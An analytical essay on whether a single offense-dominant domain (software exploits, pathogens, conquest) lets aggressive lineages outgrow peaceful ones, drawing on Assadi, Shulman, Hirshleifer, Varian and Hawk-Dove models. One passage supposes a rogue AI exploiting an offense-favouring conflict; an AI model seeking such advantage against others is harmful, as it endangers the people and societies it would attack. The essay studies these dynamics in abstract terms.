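# Whether one offense-dominant domain is enough to make aggression pay in the long run

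## The hope that strong defense will weed out aggression

Much writing on the long-term future concerns competition between agents, meaning anything that pursues aims and commands resources, such as a person, a state, a company, or perhaps one day a machine. Agents that are good at gaining and keeping resources tend to end up with more of them, and over thousands or millions of years even a small advantage could decide who holds nearly everything. If unpleasant habits help agents win, the far future could be unpleasant too, even if nobody wants it to be.

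Aggression here means taking or destroying what others hold. Growing fast or claiming a star that nobody owns doesn't count. Some writers hope that aggression will lose out in the long run because defense may take fewer resources than attack. An agent that uses its resources on failed attacks would then fall behind neighbours that use theirs to grow.

### Selection among long-lived agents

In biology, selection works through births and deaths, but it can also act on agents that live indefinitely if their holdings grow at persistently different rates. A lineage is an agent together with its copies, descendants or successors, so long as they keep its disposition. If two lineages each start with half of all resources, and one grows by 2 percent a year while the other grows by 1 percent, the faster one holds about 73 percent of the total after 100 years and more than 99 percent after 500. After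 1,000 years, the slower lineage is about 21,000 times as rich as it was at the start but owns only about one part in 19,000 of the total, even though nobody attacked it and it grew every year.

Suppose that both lineages could grow by 2 percent, but one of them diverts resources into raids on third parties. If the raids lower its growth by one percentage point on net, the raider becomes the slow lineage of the example and its share shrinks to almost nothing. This is selection against aggression, in which aggressive agents and their successors lose share of all resources to peaceful ones. If the raids raise its growth on net, the raider gains share instead. A fuller model would also have to count the victims' losses and any retaliation, but the net return on attack is already the key quantity in this one.

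An agent may decide that it does not care about its share. *On Evolved Values*, an essay on how competition shapes what people want, grants that anyone can settle for pursuing present values with present means, but tendencies like theirs then become a declining fraction of all future behaviour.

### Three ways to avoid a future nobody chose

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The world must end up persistently and significantly different from what the dominant actors would have made of it if they could have chosen before the competition began. Such a future might still be pleasant, and its inhabitants might come to like it.

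Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming yields more food per acre than foraging, so farmers became numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers migrated, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and most people would probably have kept foraging if they could have chosen. They had no such choice, because Stone Age technology didn't allow coordination among so many people. Assadi treats this as a plausible reading of the evidence, which is roughly enough for the example to work.

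*The Future of Human Evolution* raised this worry before his paper did. It described how evolution towards ever greater complexity might still eliminate everything people value, but explicitly did not predict that it would.

Selection appears weak today, since countries keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives two reasons to expect this to change. First, incomes are now far above subsistence, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, population may eventually catch up. Second, technology now changes too quickly for any practice to stay advantageous long enough to crowd out the rest, but selection will have time to work once invention slows. Values may also become easier to pass on intact. Human heirs disagree with their parents, whereas an artificial agent that does not age and stores its goals in error-corrected copies might keep the same disposition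 indefinitely.

According to Assadi, three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future. One is a world government, which could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to outcomes nobody wants. However, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even one that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth can support life.

Strong multilateral coordination could achieve the same result without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, did this on a small scale by limiting licences, drawing lots for numbered fishing spots, moving one spot over each day and policing one another. Sovereign states find this harder. Two countries may agree that the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and still fail to divide the disputed territory accordingly, because nothing stops the first from demanding more once its larger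 share has made it stronger.

The remaining condition, a strong defensive advantage, removes the need to coordinate. Without that advantage, a group that gives up a harmful but profitable practice risks losing its land to rivals that continue it. Each group would accept restraint if the others did, but none can safely go first. With strong and stable defenses, a group that abstains loses only some growth. Its neighbours may become ten times as rich and still be unable to dislodge it. It can live as it likes without treaties or inspectors, much as foragers did on islands that farmers' boats could not reach.

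Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain when all of them are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who puts each factor at one half gets a lower bound of one eighth. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi put his own figure at roughly one tenth. The true probability could be a good deal higher, since a world government might exist and blunder. A reader who is certain that strong defensive advantage will arrive can set the last factor to zero, which makes the bound zero too.

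In the paper he says it is unclear whether technology ultimately favors defense over offense, and on Hear This Idea he said he does not know which side has the advantage. He also thinks people can do little to shift the balance, because it depends mostly on what turns out to be possible to invent.

### Competing now, choosing later

Strong defense might arrive only after a long period in which everyone has to compete, and anything worth protecting might not survive until then. Assadi credits the first hopeful answer he knows of to Carl Shulman, in 2012, and its elaboration to Paul Christiano, in 2013. They argue that a group whose values are a handicap can keep those values intact, compete as hard as its rivals while it is in danger, and act on its values once it is safe from attack.

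Shulman's case concerns the settlement of space, where one civilisation wants to fill the stars with happy lives and another wants only to spread as fast as possible. The first can spread almost as fast as the second if it postpones the happy lives, which would use up resources that could launch more ships. Until then, its ships need to carry only the instructions for what to do at the end, a trivial load compared with the engines, fuel and shielding. If the instructions slow a ship by one part in a trillion, it falls a hundredth of a light-year behind over a journey of ten billion light-years.

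In the example of the two lineages, a small difference in growth became overwhelming because the competition continued indefinitely. Here the competition is finite because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so a handicap this small doesn't have time to compound into a significant one.

Christiano's version is more general. Whatever an agent wants for the far future, it has reason to survive, gather resources and defend itself in the meantime. Patient investors end up richer than impatient ones, and parents who care about distant generations have reason to put more into shaping them. Selection therefore favours patience, but among equally patient and capable agents it should not depend much on whether their ultimate aims are kind or selfish.

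*Should we expect the future to be good*, a critique of this argument, divides it into three premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that those who care most about the future will have a disproportionate effect on the next generation. According to the critique, there is no principled way to put precise probabilities on a good outcome, because the outcome depends on how a vast number of factors, many still unknown, will interact. That objection counts against confident optimism, but it doesn't affect the more modest claim that values need not disappear merely because their holders had to compete for a while.

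Assadi cites Brian Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) as a more sceptical view. Darwinian competition arises repeatedly in physical, biological and social systems, and cooperation often does too, as in multicellular bodies and human societies. Tomasik considers it unclear whether such competition or the deliberate decisions of a unified government will determine the future. His doubt matters for an agent that plans to compete now and spend its savings later on what it values, because it will never get to spend them if neither a government nor strong defense ends the competition.

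The plan also requires a patient agent to match whatever its rivals do, which is known as the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption fails against some rivals. For example, an agent that cares only about expansion will burn a galaxy for a slight gain in speed, while an agent that wants to build something with the galaxy will hesitate. The two also cannot strike a bargain. Rivals that want resources for different purposes could agree to slow down because both would prefer to waste less, but an agent that values expansion for its own sake does not share that interest. An agent that refuses to lie or kill can be at a similar disadvantage against a rival that does both.

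Strong defense would limit much of this damage, since the patient agent could at least keep what it had reached. If defense were weak, the patient agent would have to maintain an arsenal against a rival that does not want to disarm, and the competition would never end. Coordination works well when all sides regret the waste, but if one agent does not, the remaining options are to prevent such an agent from arising, to restrain it, or to be able to hold it off.

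### What secure borders would do to shares

Suppose the safe period does come. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events this century might shape the very distant future, describes how, if star systems are strongly defense-dominant, whoever holds one could keep it indefinitely, even against a stronger neighbour. The first distribution of systems, whether decided by auction, an agreed principle or finders keepers, would affect everything afterwards, because it could be changed by trade or gifts but not by conquest.

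Earlier periods of strong defense did not last. Castles and trenches favoured the defender until attackers found a way past them. Forethought suggests that the future might differ because invention may end. If defense still has the advantage once civilisation has discovered essentially everything it can, no new weapon will overturn it. This condition is demanding because defense must hold against every weapon that anyone could ever build, including those nobody has thought of yet.

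Secure borders would not by themselves weed out aggressive agents, because every lineage would keep the share of star systems it already had. A lineage that was willing to attack but held back because it expected no gain would keep all its systems, including any it seized before the defenses became strong. Only a lineage that kept attacking at a loss would shrink. Strong defense therefore selects against aggressive conduct more reliably than against an aggressive disposition, and a disposition that survives without being acted on could matter again if an attack that took few resources ever became possible.

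The hope here is only that aggression will not pay, and selection for speed is a separate problem. On Hear This Idea, Assadi considered a world in which nobody can use violence and whoever reaches a star first keeps it for good. Selection might still favour those most obsessed with grabbing stars. Shulman's argument suggests that the obsession may bring little extra territory, but that doesn't depend on defense.

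### One balance or many

Forethought describes defense-dominance as a situation in which defending territory, resources or positions of power is significantly easier and cheaper than attacking them. That definition needs to be more specific for a world with several kinds of weapon. A domain is one kind of attack, such as pathogens, software exploits or armed conquest, together with the defenses against it. A domain is offense-dominant if an attacker needs fewer resources to achieve a given aim than a defender needs to prevent it, and defense-dominant if the reverse is true.

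An example from the same interview shows why the words "a given aim" matter. If every state owned a bomb that could destroy the world, no state could safely invade another, because the victim could threaten to set its bomb off. Assadi first offered this as a case of defensive advantage, then passed on a warning from Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, that it is odd to call a world-destroying bomb defensive. Both have a point, because such bombs make conquest very hard and destruction very easy. Whether the defender has the advantage depends on whether the attacker wants to conquer or to destroy.

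The arguments for hope mostly leave out such differences. Assadi writes of the ultimate balance of technology, as if there were only one. Forethought comes closer, with the possibility of extreme and persistent defense-dominance "across multiple domains", but multiple domains need not be all of them, and an aggressor can choose where to attack. Suppose there are ten ways of seizing a neighbour's resources, each of which would bring in one unit. Nine of them use up ten units and the tenth uses up half a unit. An aggressor who chooses the tenth method gains half a unit, even though the neighbour looks overwhelmingly safe on average because attacks use up about nine times what they yield.

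The example assumes a prize, but real attacks do not always yield one. An attacker may use few resources to kill a population with a pathogen and gain nothing it can use. Attack takes fewer resources than defense in an offense-dominant domain, but it can still waste the attacker's resources. If defense takes fewer resources than attack in every domain except one, and that exception lasts, do aggressive lineages still lose share to peaceful ones, or can that one domain make aggression advantageous despite the defenses in all the others?

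## How separate defenses combine

Nine strong defenses might make up for a weak tenth, or the weak one might make the other nine nearly useless. Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods such as sea walls, which benefit everyone nearby, including those who did not help pay for them.

### Three rules for a shared defense

Economists traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Jack Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contribution provides. For example, if each family on an island maintains one stretch of dike, the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts. This tends to happen when a community is after one overwhelmingly important prize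 that any member might secure.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three rules to a walled city. The city's defense depends on the sum of efforts if all the work adds to the wall's strength, on the smallest effort if the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, and on the largest effort if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

Varian then worked out who would supply the effort. Each agent compares the value v it places on a successful defense with the cost c of a unit of effort, and stops when another unit would no longer be worth its cost. For example, suppose the city holds with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts, depending on the rule. An agent working alone would then stop when the chance of failure fell to c/v. A merchant who values the city's safety at ten times the cost of a unit of effort would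 stop at a 90 percent chance of holding, while a labourer who values it at only twice the cost would stop at 50 percent.

If efforts add up, the merchant does all the work to reach 90 percent and the labourer does nothing. The best-shot rule gives the same result. Under the weakest-link rule, the labourer stops at 50 percent and so does the merchant, because raising one stretch of wall doesn't help if the next stays low. They could also both stop at a lower level, since neither gains by building higher alone, but Varian treats the best of these outcomes as the likely one.

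Free riding, such as a labourer leaving the merchant to pay, doesn't work under the weakest-link rule, because nobody else can make up for a missing stretch of wall. Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in public goods should be milder under this rule than under the sum rule, and most severe under the best-shot rule. He thought this might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival can depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the predicted pattern in experiments with all three rules.

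Less free riding does not always mean more safety. If the merchant and the labourer face the same cost and aim for what is best for them jointly, they would choose about 92 percent under the sum rule, barely more than the 90 percent they reach separately. Under the weakest-link rule they would choose about 83 percent, far above the 50 percent they reach separately. The weakest-link shortfall comes from the difference between the two, since Varian shows that any number of identical agents reach the best level by themselves under that rule. When agents differ, larger groups tend to be less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because each newcomer may be the most reluctant so far, and more reliable under the sum rule, because a newcomer may be the keenest.

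*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) simulates 5,000 organisations under attack from 50 ransomware groups, which lock a victim's data and demand payment. The organisations did better when they had to spend at least 2 percent of their resources on security each round than when each spent whatever maximised its own expected payoff. Hastings and Sethumadhavan take this as evidence that security is a weakest-link game. The result is good evidence of poor coordination, but agents also spend too little under Varian's sum rule, so a compulsory minimum might help there too.

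A lineage that provides all its own defenses has nobody to free ride on, but how those defenses combine still depends on what a breach would do. If any single breach would destroy the lineage, it is only as secure as its least secure part, which is called a weakest-link structure. If each breach loses it one star system out of thousands, its total loss is the sum of the separate losses. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, show that when the prize is the total value of the battlefields won, and spending on one does not affect costs on another, each side can treat every battlefield as a separate contest.

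Many cases lie in between. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) gives a formula for them, in which contributions are ranked from smallest to largest and each has a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If all the weights are one, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of one and the others zero, it is the weakest-link rule. If the weights start at one for the smallest contribution and decline for larger ones, the society's worst defense matters most, but the others still count.

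### Chains and layers

The same distinction appears when the defenses are chances of holding rather than amounts of effort. Suppose a lineage survives only if all its defenses hold, and a breach in one makes a breach in another neither more nor less likely. The chance of survival is then the product of the separate chances:

P(all hold) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each factor is at most one, so the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. This limit applies even if the breaches are not independent, because the lineage cannot survive more often than its weakest defense holds.

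If nine domains each have a 0.1 percent chance of a breach and a tenth has a 30 percent chance, the chance that all ten hold is 0.999⁹ × 0.7, or about 69 percent. Perfecting the nine good defenses raises it only to 70 percent, whereas halving the risk in the bad domain raises it to 84 percent. The bad domain's effect grows with time. If these risks are per century and stay constant, the lineage has about a 16 percent chance of lasting five centuries, compared with about 96 percent without the bad domain.

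Layering defenses has the opposite effect, because the attacker, rather than the defender, now needs everything to go right. If an attacker must get through three independent barriers and has a 30 percent chance at each, the chance of passing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent. Each barrier alone is as weak as the bad domain in the last example, but together they stop more than 97 percent of attacks. This depends on the barriers being independent. If one trick opens all three, the attacker's chance is still 30 percent.

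Most real systems contain both patterns, and security engineers map them with attack graphs, which show the positions an intruder can reach and the steps between them. For example, an intruder might have two routes to the digital control for a settlement's air supply. The route through the settlement's mail system has three barriers, and the intruder has a 30 percent chance of passing each, or 2.7 percent overall. The route through a contractor's laptop has two barriers, with chances of 50 and 40 percent, or 20 percent overall. The barriers along each route work as layers, but the two routes form a weakest-link structure because the intruder needs only one of them.

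The table gives the intruder's chances if he tries both routes and every step is independent. He gets past each added barrier 30 percent of the time.

| Barrier added | Mail route | Contractor route | At least one route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.7% | 20% | 22.2% |
| On the mail route | 0.8% | 20% | 20.6% |
| On the contractor route | 2.7% | 6% | 8.5% |
| On both routes | 0.8% | 6% | 6.8% |

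The same barrier is about nine times as useful on the contractor route as on the mail route. If both routes pass through a common point just before the control, one barrier there can cover both.

An attacker generally needs to overcome the defenses in only one domain. For example, an attacker with a suitable pathogen does not also need to defeat the victim's army. Some protections, such as the ability to rebuild after any kind of disaster, cover several domains at once, so they are worth more than their performance in any single domain suggests.

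### When attackers choose where to strike

Treating each domain's chance of a breach as fixed ignores the attacker's choices. A domain may have only a 0.1 percent chance of a breach because attackers prefer an easier one. If the victim secures the easier domain, attackers may put more effort into the others.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analysed a contest between a defender who must hold every front and an attacker who needs to break only one. Both decide at the same time how much to spend on each front, and each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the total spending there. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, restate the solution and prove that it is the only equilibrium, the only pair of plans in which neither side could do better by changing its own plan alone.

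A defender gains D by holding all n fronts, and an attacker gains A by breaking one. As long as D is at least (n − 1)A, both sides spread their spending evenly, and each front holds with probability D/(D + A). If D is 200 and A is 40, a single front holds 83 percent of the time, and the defender's net gain is 139. With four fronts, each still holds 83 percent of the time, but all four hold only 48 percent of the time, and the defender's net gain falls to 32. With six fronts, the net gain is zero. Beyond six, the defender sometimes gives up without spending anything, and with eleven it does so half the time.

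Clark and Konrad find that even a defender with an advantage on every front has its payoff fall to zero when there are enough fronts. This is worse than the problem of a single gap, since a lineage could be ahead in every domain and still gain nothing, on balance, from defending itself. However, the result depends on there being many fronts and on the attacker taking the whole prize by winning any one of them.

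In this model the attacker spends something on every front, because the first units spent on a front are the most effective. If the larger force always wins, the attacker instead strikes at most one front, chosen at random, and varies the size of its force, while the defender has to defend every front. With the same prizes and four fronts, the defender spends 80 on average and the attacker spends 16. The attacker gains nothing on average, so the ability to strike anywhere can force the victim to spend heavily without being profitable for the attacker.

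Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 students at Purdue University, who played as attackers and defenders of four targets. When the larger force always won, attackers mostly struck one target or none, as predicted. When chance played a larger part, they were predicted to attack all four, but they did so less than a quarter of the time. More than half the time, they attacked one target or none. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when one success is enough. Students playing for small sums are poor proxies for states or ancient lineages, but the experiment suggests that attackers may concentrate their forces even when spreading them is the better strategy in the model.

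Attackers have even more reason to concentrate their efforts when some targets are easier than others. When British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell. But criminals began using cloned cards to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud without a physical card rose much more than the banks had forecast. Böhme and Moore (2010) describe this sequence as an "iterated weakest link", in which attackers find the weakest point, defenders fix it and attackers find the next.

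In their model, a defender knows what each protection costs but is unsure which attacks are cheapest to carry out. The attacker does know, and each round uses the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. Their example has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million, and each successful attack does $25,000 of damage. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. A defender who is certain of these costs blocks the first eleven, the ones that cost the attacker no more than the damage they do.

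With moderate uncertainty, a defender who has only one chance to invest blocks twelve attacks and suffers a breach in 2.4 percent of rounds. A defender who can add protections later starts with nine and suffers a breach in 6.1 percent of rounds, but its return on security spending is 53 percent instead of 31 percent because it spends less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. With higher uncertainty, the defender with only one chance protects nothing, while the one who can wait starts with seven protections. A defender can therefore be rational to leave some gaps open and fix whichever ones the attacker uses.

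Böhme and Moore point out that their model covers only the defender's own costs and ignores the harm that its breaches do to others. The defender in the example can learn from a breach because it loses only 2.5 percent of the asset's value, whereas a lineage may not survive its first breach. The method also requires that the defender can eventually close a gap with an acceptable amount of resources. If one domain stays offense-dominant forever, closing the gaps in others merely pushes attackers towards it.

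Attackers can switch between victims as well as between methods. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* includes total-effort and weakest-link games, along with a "weakest target" game in which attackers pick the least protected victim. In that game, a lineage can escape attack by being slightly safer than its neighbours, but this doesn't help the group, because someone is always the least protected.

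An expensive defense may still be worth paying for. Varian also considers a single attacker and a single defender, and the outcome depends on the ratio of each side's cost per unit of effort to what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do all it can while the attack continues. A defender whose cost per unit of effort is three times the attacker's can therefore deter an attack if it has more than three times as much at stake. That is quite plausible when the defender is fighting for its life and the attacker for some extra land, although the defender must still be able to afford the defense.

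### Does the attacker really need to succeed only once?

According to a popular saying, a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. The US congressional inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 made much the same point about terrorists. The saying has some force when attacks are repeated, because a defense that stops 99 percent of attacks has only about a 37 percent chance of stopping 100 in a row.

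People who defend computer networks sometimes reply that they need to notice only one of an intruder's mistakes. An intrusion may take ten steps, from finding a way in to copying the data and leaving. If each step has an independent 10 percent chance of raising the alarm, the intruder gets through unnoticed only about 35 percent of the time.

These claims are compatible. The saying applies to a choice among routes or to repeated attempts, and the reply applies to the steps within one attempt. Which matters more depends partly on what happens after the alarm. If the defender can identify and disable the intruder, the intruder's chance of success stays at 35 percent. If the intruder can try again, his chance of at least one unnoticed success rises to 88 percent after five attempts. An alarm also helps little if the damage is complete before anyone can respond, and some attacks have only one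 step that a defender has a realistic chance of detecting.

The saying also leaves out what failed attempts use up. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success needs 100 attempts on average. If each attempt uses one unit of resources and success brings in 50, an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed eventually, but will lose 50 units on average. A terrorist who wants one spectacular success may accept that loss, but an aggressor who wants to grow cannot keep taking such losses.

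### Adding up separate balances

If domains, aims and opponents all differ, it is not obvious what it means for a whole world to be defense-dominant. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance*, a 2026 essay from the blog The Course Correct, argues that there is no single balance. It measures each balance by comparing the attacker's cost with the defender's for a particular attacker, victim and aim.

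The essay describes three imaginary countries called Countryland, Nationplace and Stateground. Seizing half of mountainous Nationplace would cost Countryland three times as much as it would cost Nationplace to prevent it, a ratio of 3:1 that favors defense. Seizing all of Nationplace might have a ratio of only 1:1, because its small population could not defend the whole territory. Countryland is so exposed that an attack on it by Nationplace has a ratio of 1:6.

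Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives a compound balance of 1:2. The essay takes this measure from the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann. Countryland is at a disadvantage when it attacks Nationplace and at a greater one when it defends itself. Nationplace has the advantage in both roles, but more so as the attacker. Both countries therefore have some reason to strike first, even though one of the two ratios favours defense.

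Countryland then builds impenetrable walls along its borders with both neighbours. Nationplace's attack now has a ratio of 1:1 and the compound balance becomes 3:1, so both countries have reason not to attack. But Stateground has a secret stock of highly contagious pathogens. It has never used them because it fears they would spread back to its own people, and it cannot afford the defenses to stop them. The walls would now block that spread, making a biological attack on Countryland safer for Stateground.

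The earlier calculation multiplied fixed chances, which assumes that improving one defense doesn't change the others, but the walls show how it can. In Böhme and Moore's model, one protection can make another cheaper or more expensive for the defender, but here a protection against one enemy gives another enemy less to lose by attacking. According to the essay, the danger might be small if enough people still cross the border to carry the disease back, and an alliance with Stateground might remove it. Countryland might also do better to spend the money on defenses against disease.

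In the essay's example, Countryland's compound balance with Stateground is now 1:50, and its balance with Nationplace is 3:1. The essay tests a geometric mean as a way to combine them. The square root of 3 × 1/50 is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4, so the system as a whole favours offense. But if Countryland improved its balance with Nationplace from 3:1 to 50:1, the mean would rise to exactly 1:1 and the system would look balanced, even though Stateground could destroy Countryland as easily as before.

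Taking the lowest ratio instead of the mean would give 1:50 in both cases, which fits the danger to Countryland better. However, it would also give 1:50 if Stateground's cheap weapon could only break windows. The essay mentions two other options. One is to weight each conflict by its expected harm. The other is to check whether any conflict favours offense beyond some threshold, since one such conflict might be enough for a rogue AI to exploit. The essay does not choose between them and calls the right rule an open question.

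Part of the difficulty is that victims and attackers need to calculate different things. Countryland wants to know its chance of surviving every threat at once, which depends mostly on its weakest defense against a fatal attack. Stateground wants to know which of its possible attacks, if any, would leave it better off. Neither can work this out from the compound ratio of 1:50, which compares only costs and omits what a successful attack would destroy or bring in.

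## When one offense-dominant domain makes aggression pay

An aggressor that can choose how to attack needs only one method that leaves it better off. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this could change the shares of aggressive and peaceful lineages.

### The return on an attack

Suppose an aggressor makes one attack in each period, which might be a year or a century. In a given domain, the attack succeeds with probability p and captures G. It uses up c whether it succeeds or not. With probability r, the victim or its allies punish the attacker, who then loses L. The attacker's average net return is

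v = pG − c − rL.

G, c and L are shares of the attacker's own resources, so a v of 0.01 means that attacking adds 1 percent to what it has each period. Three domains might look like this:

| Domain | p | G | c | rL | v |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Conquest | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.125 |
| Software exploits | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 | +0.005 |
| Pathogen that captures nothing | any | 0 | above 0 | 0 or more | negative |

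A successful conquest would increase the aggressor's resources by half, but an attempt succeeds only one time in twenty and uses up a tenth of those resources. Exploits steal much less, but they work half the time and use up little. The pathogen brings in nothing, so v is negative however few resources the weapon takes.

The aggressor will therefore use exploits and gain 0.5 percent per period. A wall that halved the chance of a successful invasion would lower v for conquest to −0.1375, but neither it nor any other defense against conquest would slow the aggressor's growth. Selection works against aggression only if v is negative in every domain.

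The replicator rule is a standard tool for tracking such shares over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), a type's share in the next generation is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness of the population. Fitness can mean growth in resources as well as number of offspring. If aggressors start with 1 percent of all resources and everything else is equal, the extra 0.5 percent raises their share to about 1.6 percent after 100 periods, 11 percent after 500, 60 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 1,500.

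A small change in punishment would reverse this. Suppose punishment for an exploit takes 5 percent of the attacker's resources. In the table, the attacker is punished 10 percent of the time, so rL is 0.005. If that chance rose to 22 percent, rL would be 0.011 and v would fall to −0.001. If aggressors kept attacking, their share of all resources would fall from 1 percent to less than 0.4 percent in 1,000 periods. Lowering the exploits' chance of success from 50 to 35 percent would have the same effect.

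An offense-dominant domain can stop being profitable for attackers. Suppose a victim as rich as the attacker could block exploits by spending 0.015 per period. The domain is offense-dominant because the attack uses up only 0.01, less than the defense. But a victim that expects an attack every period loses 0.02 on average without the defense, so it would do better to block the exploits. If blocking them took 0.03, the victim would do better to accept the thefts, and aggression would stay profitable unless it was punished enough. Aggression in such a domain therefore stays profitable only if the defense uses more than it saves, or if victims fail to adopt a defense that is worth having.

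### What the model leaves out

This model doesn't subtract what exploits capture from the peaceful lineages' resources, though in reality those gains come from somebody. If the peaceful lineages bear all these losses, aggressors reach a half share of all resources after about 600 periods instead of about 920.

Other omitted factors favour the peaceful side. The return on exploits stays at 0.5 percent for 1,000 periods only if attackers find new flaws as fast as defenders repair old ones. An aggressor may also lose trading partners. If its neighbours' distrust slowed its growth by 0.6 percent per period, that loss alone would outweigh its net gain of 0.5 percent from exploits.

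Averages can also hide the risk of ruin. Suppose punishment for exploits is rare but total, so that an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance per period of losing everything. rL and v stay the same as in the table, but a single aggressor now has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 1,000 periods. Out of 1,000 independent aggressors, about seven would survive, and each would be roughly 21,000 times richer than if it had never attacked. Aggression could thus spread through a large population even though nearly every aggressor lost everything. If there were only a few aggressors, probably none would survive.

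In the model, v also stays fixed however common aggression becomes. When aggressors own 1 percent of everything, they have plenty of peaceful victims, but by the time they own 60 percent, many of their targets are other aggressors, who may fight back.

### When aggressors meet each other

Biologists study this problem with the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals compete for a prize worth V. A Hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and a Dove retreats as soon as its opponent attacks. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, while two Doves share it. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win V or lose C through injury, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average.

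If Hawks make up a share h of the population and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

Dove: (1 − h)V/2.

Hawks and Doves do equally well when h = V/C. Below that level Hawks do better and become more common, and above it they injure each other so often that Doves do better. If the loss from an injury is ten times the value of the prize, Hawks settle at 10 percent of the population. If it is twice the value, they settle at half. If it is less than the value, being a Hawk is always better and the Doves disappear.

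The severity of injuries also determines how much everyone loses by fighting. In a population of Doves, each animal gets half the prize on average. When an injury does ten times as much harm as the prize is worth, the average falls to 45 percent of the prize, and when it does twice as much, the average falls to 25 percent. When the harm only slightly exceeds the value of the prize, nearly all the animals are Hawks, and they lose almost as much from injuries as they gain from prizes.

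The example with exploits can include the same effect. Suppose aggressors choose victims at random, and hitting another aggressor starts a fight that uses up an extra 0.02. If aggressors own a share x of all resources, the average return is 0.005 − 0.02x, which reaches zero when x is 25 percent. Raising rL from 0.005 to 0.008 would lower that share to 10 percent. Selection against aggression can therefore fail partially, with a single gap supporting a permanent minority of aggressors rather than a complete takeover. This result depends on aggressors attacking each other. If they could recognise one another and agreed to rob only peaceful actors, they could grow until they ran out of victims.

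The game grew out of a more detailed simulation in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973). Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals with dangerous weapons so rarely use them on their own kind. Many male snakes, for example, wrestle each other without using their fangs. The simulation had five strategies and ran 2,000 contests for each possible pairing. Winning added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100, with smaller adjustments for scratches and time saved. Each dangerous blow had a 10 percent chance of causing a serious injury.

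A Hawk averaged 80 points against a Mouse, which never used dangerous blows and fled from them, but lost 19.5 against another Hawk. A Mouse gained 19.5 against a Hawk, mostly because it left early and unhurt. Mice could therefore invade a population of Hawks. A population of Retaliators, which fought harmlessly unless their opponent used a dangerous blow, was much more stable. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other, while a Hawk lost 18.1 against them.

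But a Mouse did exactly as well among Retaliators as a Retaliator did, so Mice could become more common by chance. Once Mice made up more than 7 percent of the population, individuals gained by occasionally trying a dangerous blow and continuing if the opponent didn't strike back. The same could happen to lineages during a long peace if those that stopped preparing to retaliate did as well as those that stayed ready.

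Retaliation also has to be possible. Maynard Smith and Price found that moderate changes to their numbers did not alter the result. But raising the chance of serious injury per blow from 10 to 90 percent would make Hawk stable, because whoever struck first would usually win before the opponent could respond. Hawk would also become the best strategy if retreating unhurt were as bad as being seriously injured. An offense-dominant domain is thus especially dangerous if one attack can disable the victim's means of striking back, or if the victim has nowhere to retreat.

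### Destruction without capture

The pathogen in the table has a negative v because v includes only what the attacker holds. But destroying a rival can still increase the attacker's share of what remains.

Suppose ten actors have one unit of resources each. One of them uses 0.05 units to destroy another and all its resources. The eight bystanders still have one unit each, and each one's share of the total rises from 10 percent to about 11.2 percent. The attacker's share rises to only 10.6 percent. All nine survivors benefit equally from the victim's destruction, but only the attacker uses up resources, so it would have been better off if another actor had attacked the victim.

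The attack can still increase the attacker's share of total resources, because it leaves one fewer peaceful actor. With N equal actors, the share grows only if the attack uses up less than 1/(N − 1) of the attacker's resources. The limit is 11 percent for ten actors, 0.1 percent for about a thousand and one part in a million for about a million. With only two actors, the attacker can use up almost everything it has and still gain, since its share rises from half to all of what remains.

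The number of actors doesn't matter if a weapon eliminates everyone except its user, because no bystanders are left to benefit. An aggressor that used up 90 percent of its resources on such a weapon would still own everything that was left, and could take any of the victims' resources that survived.

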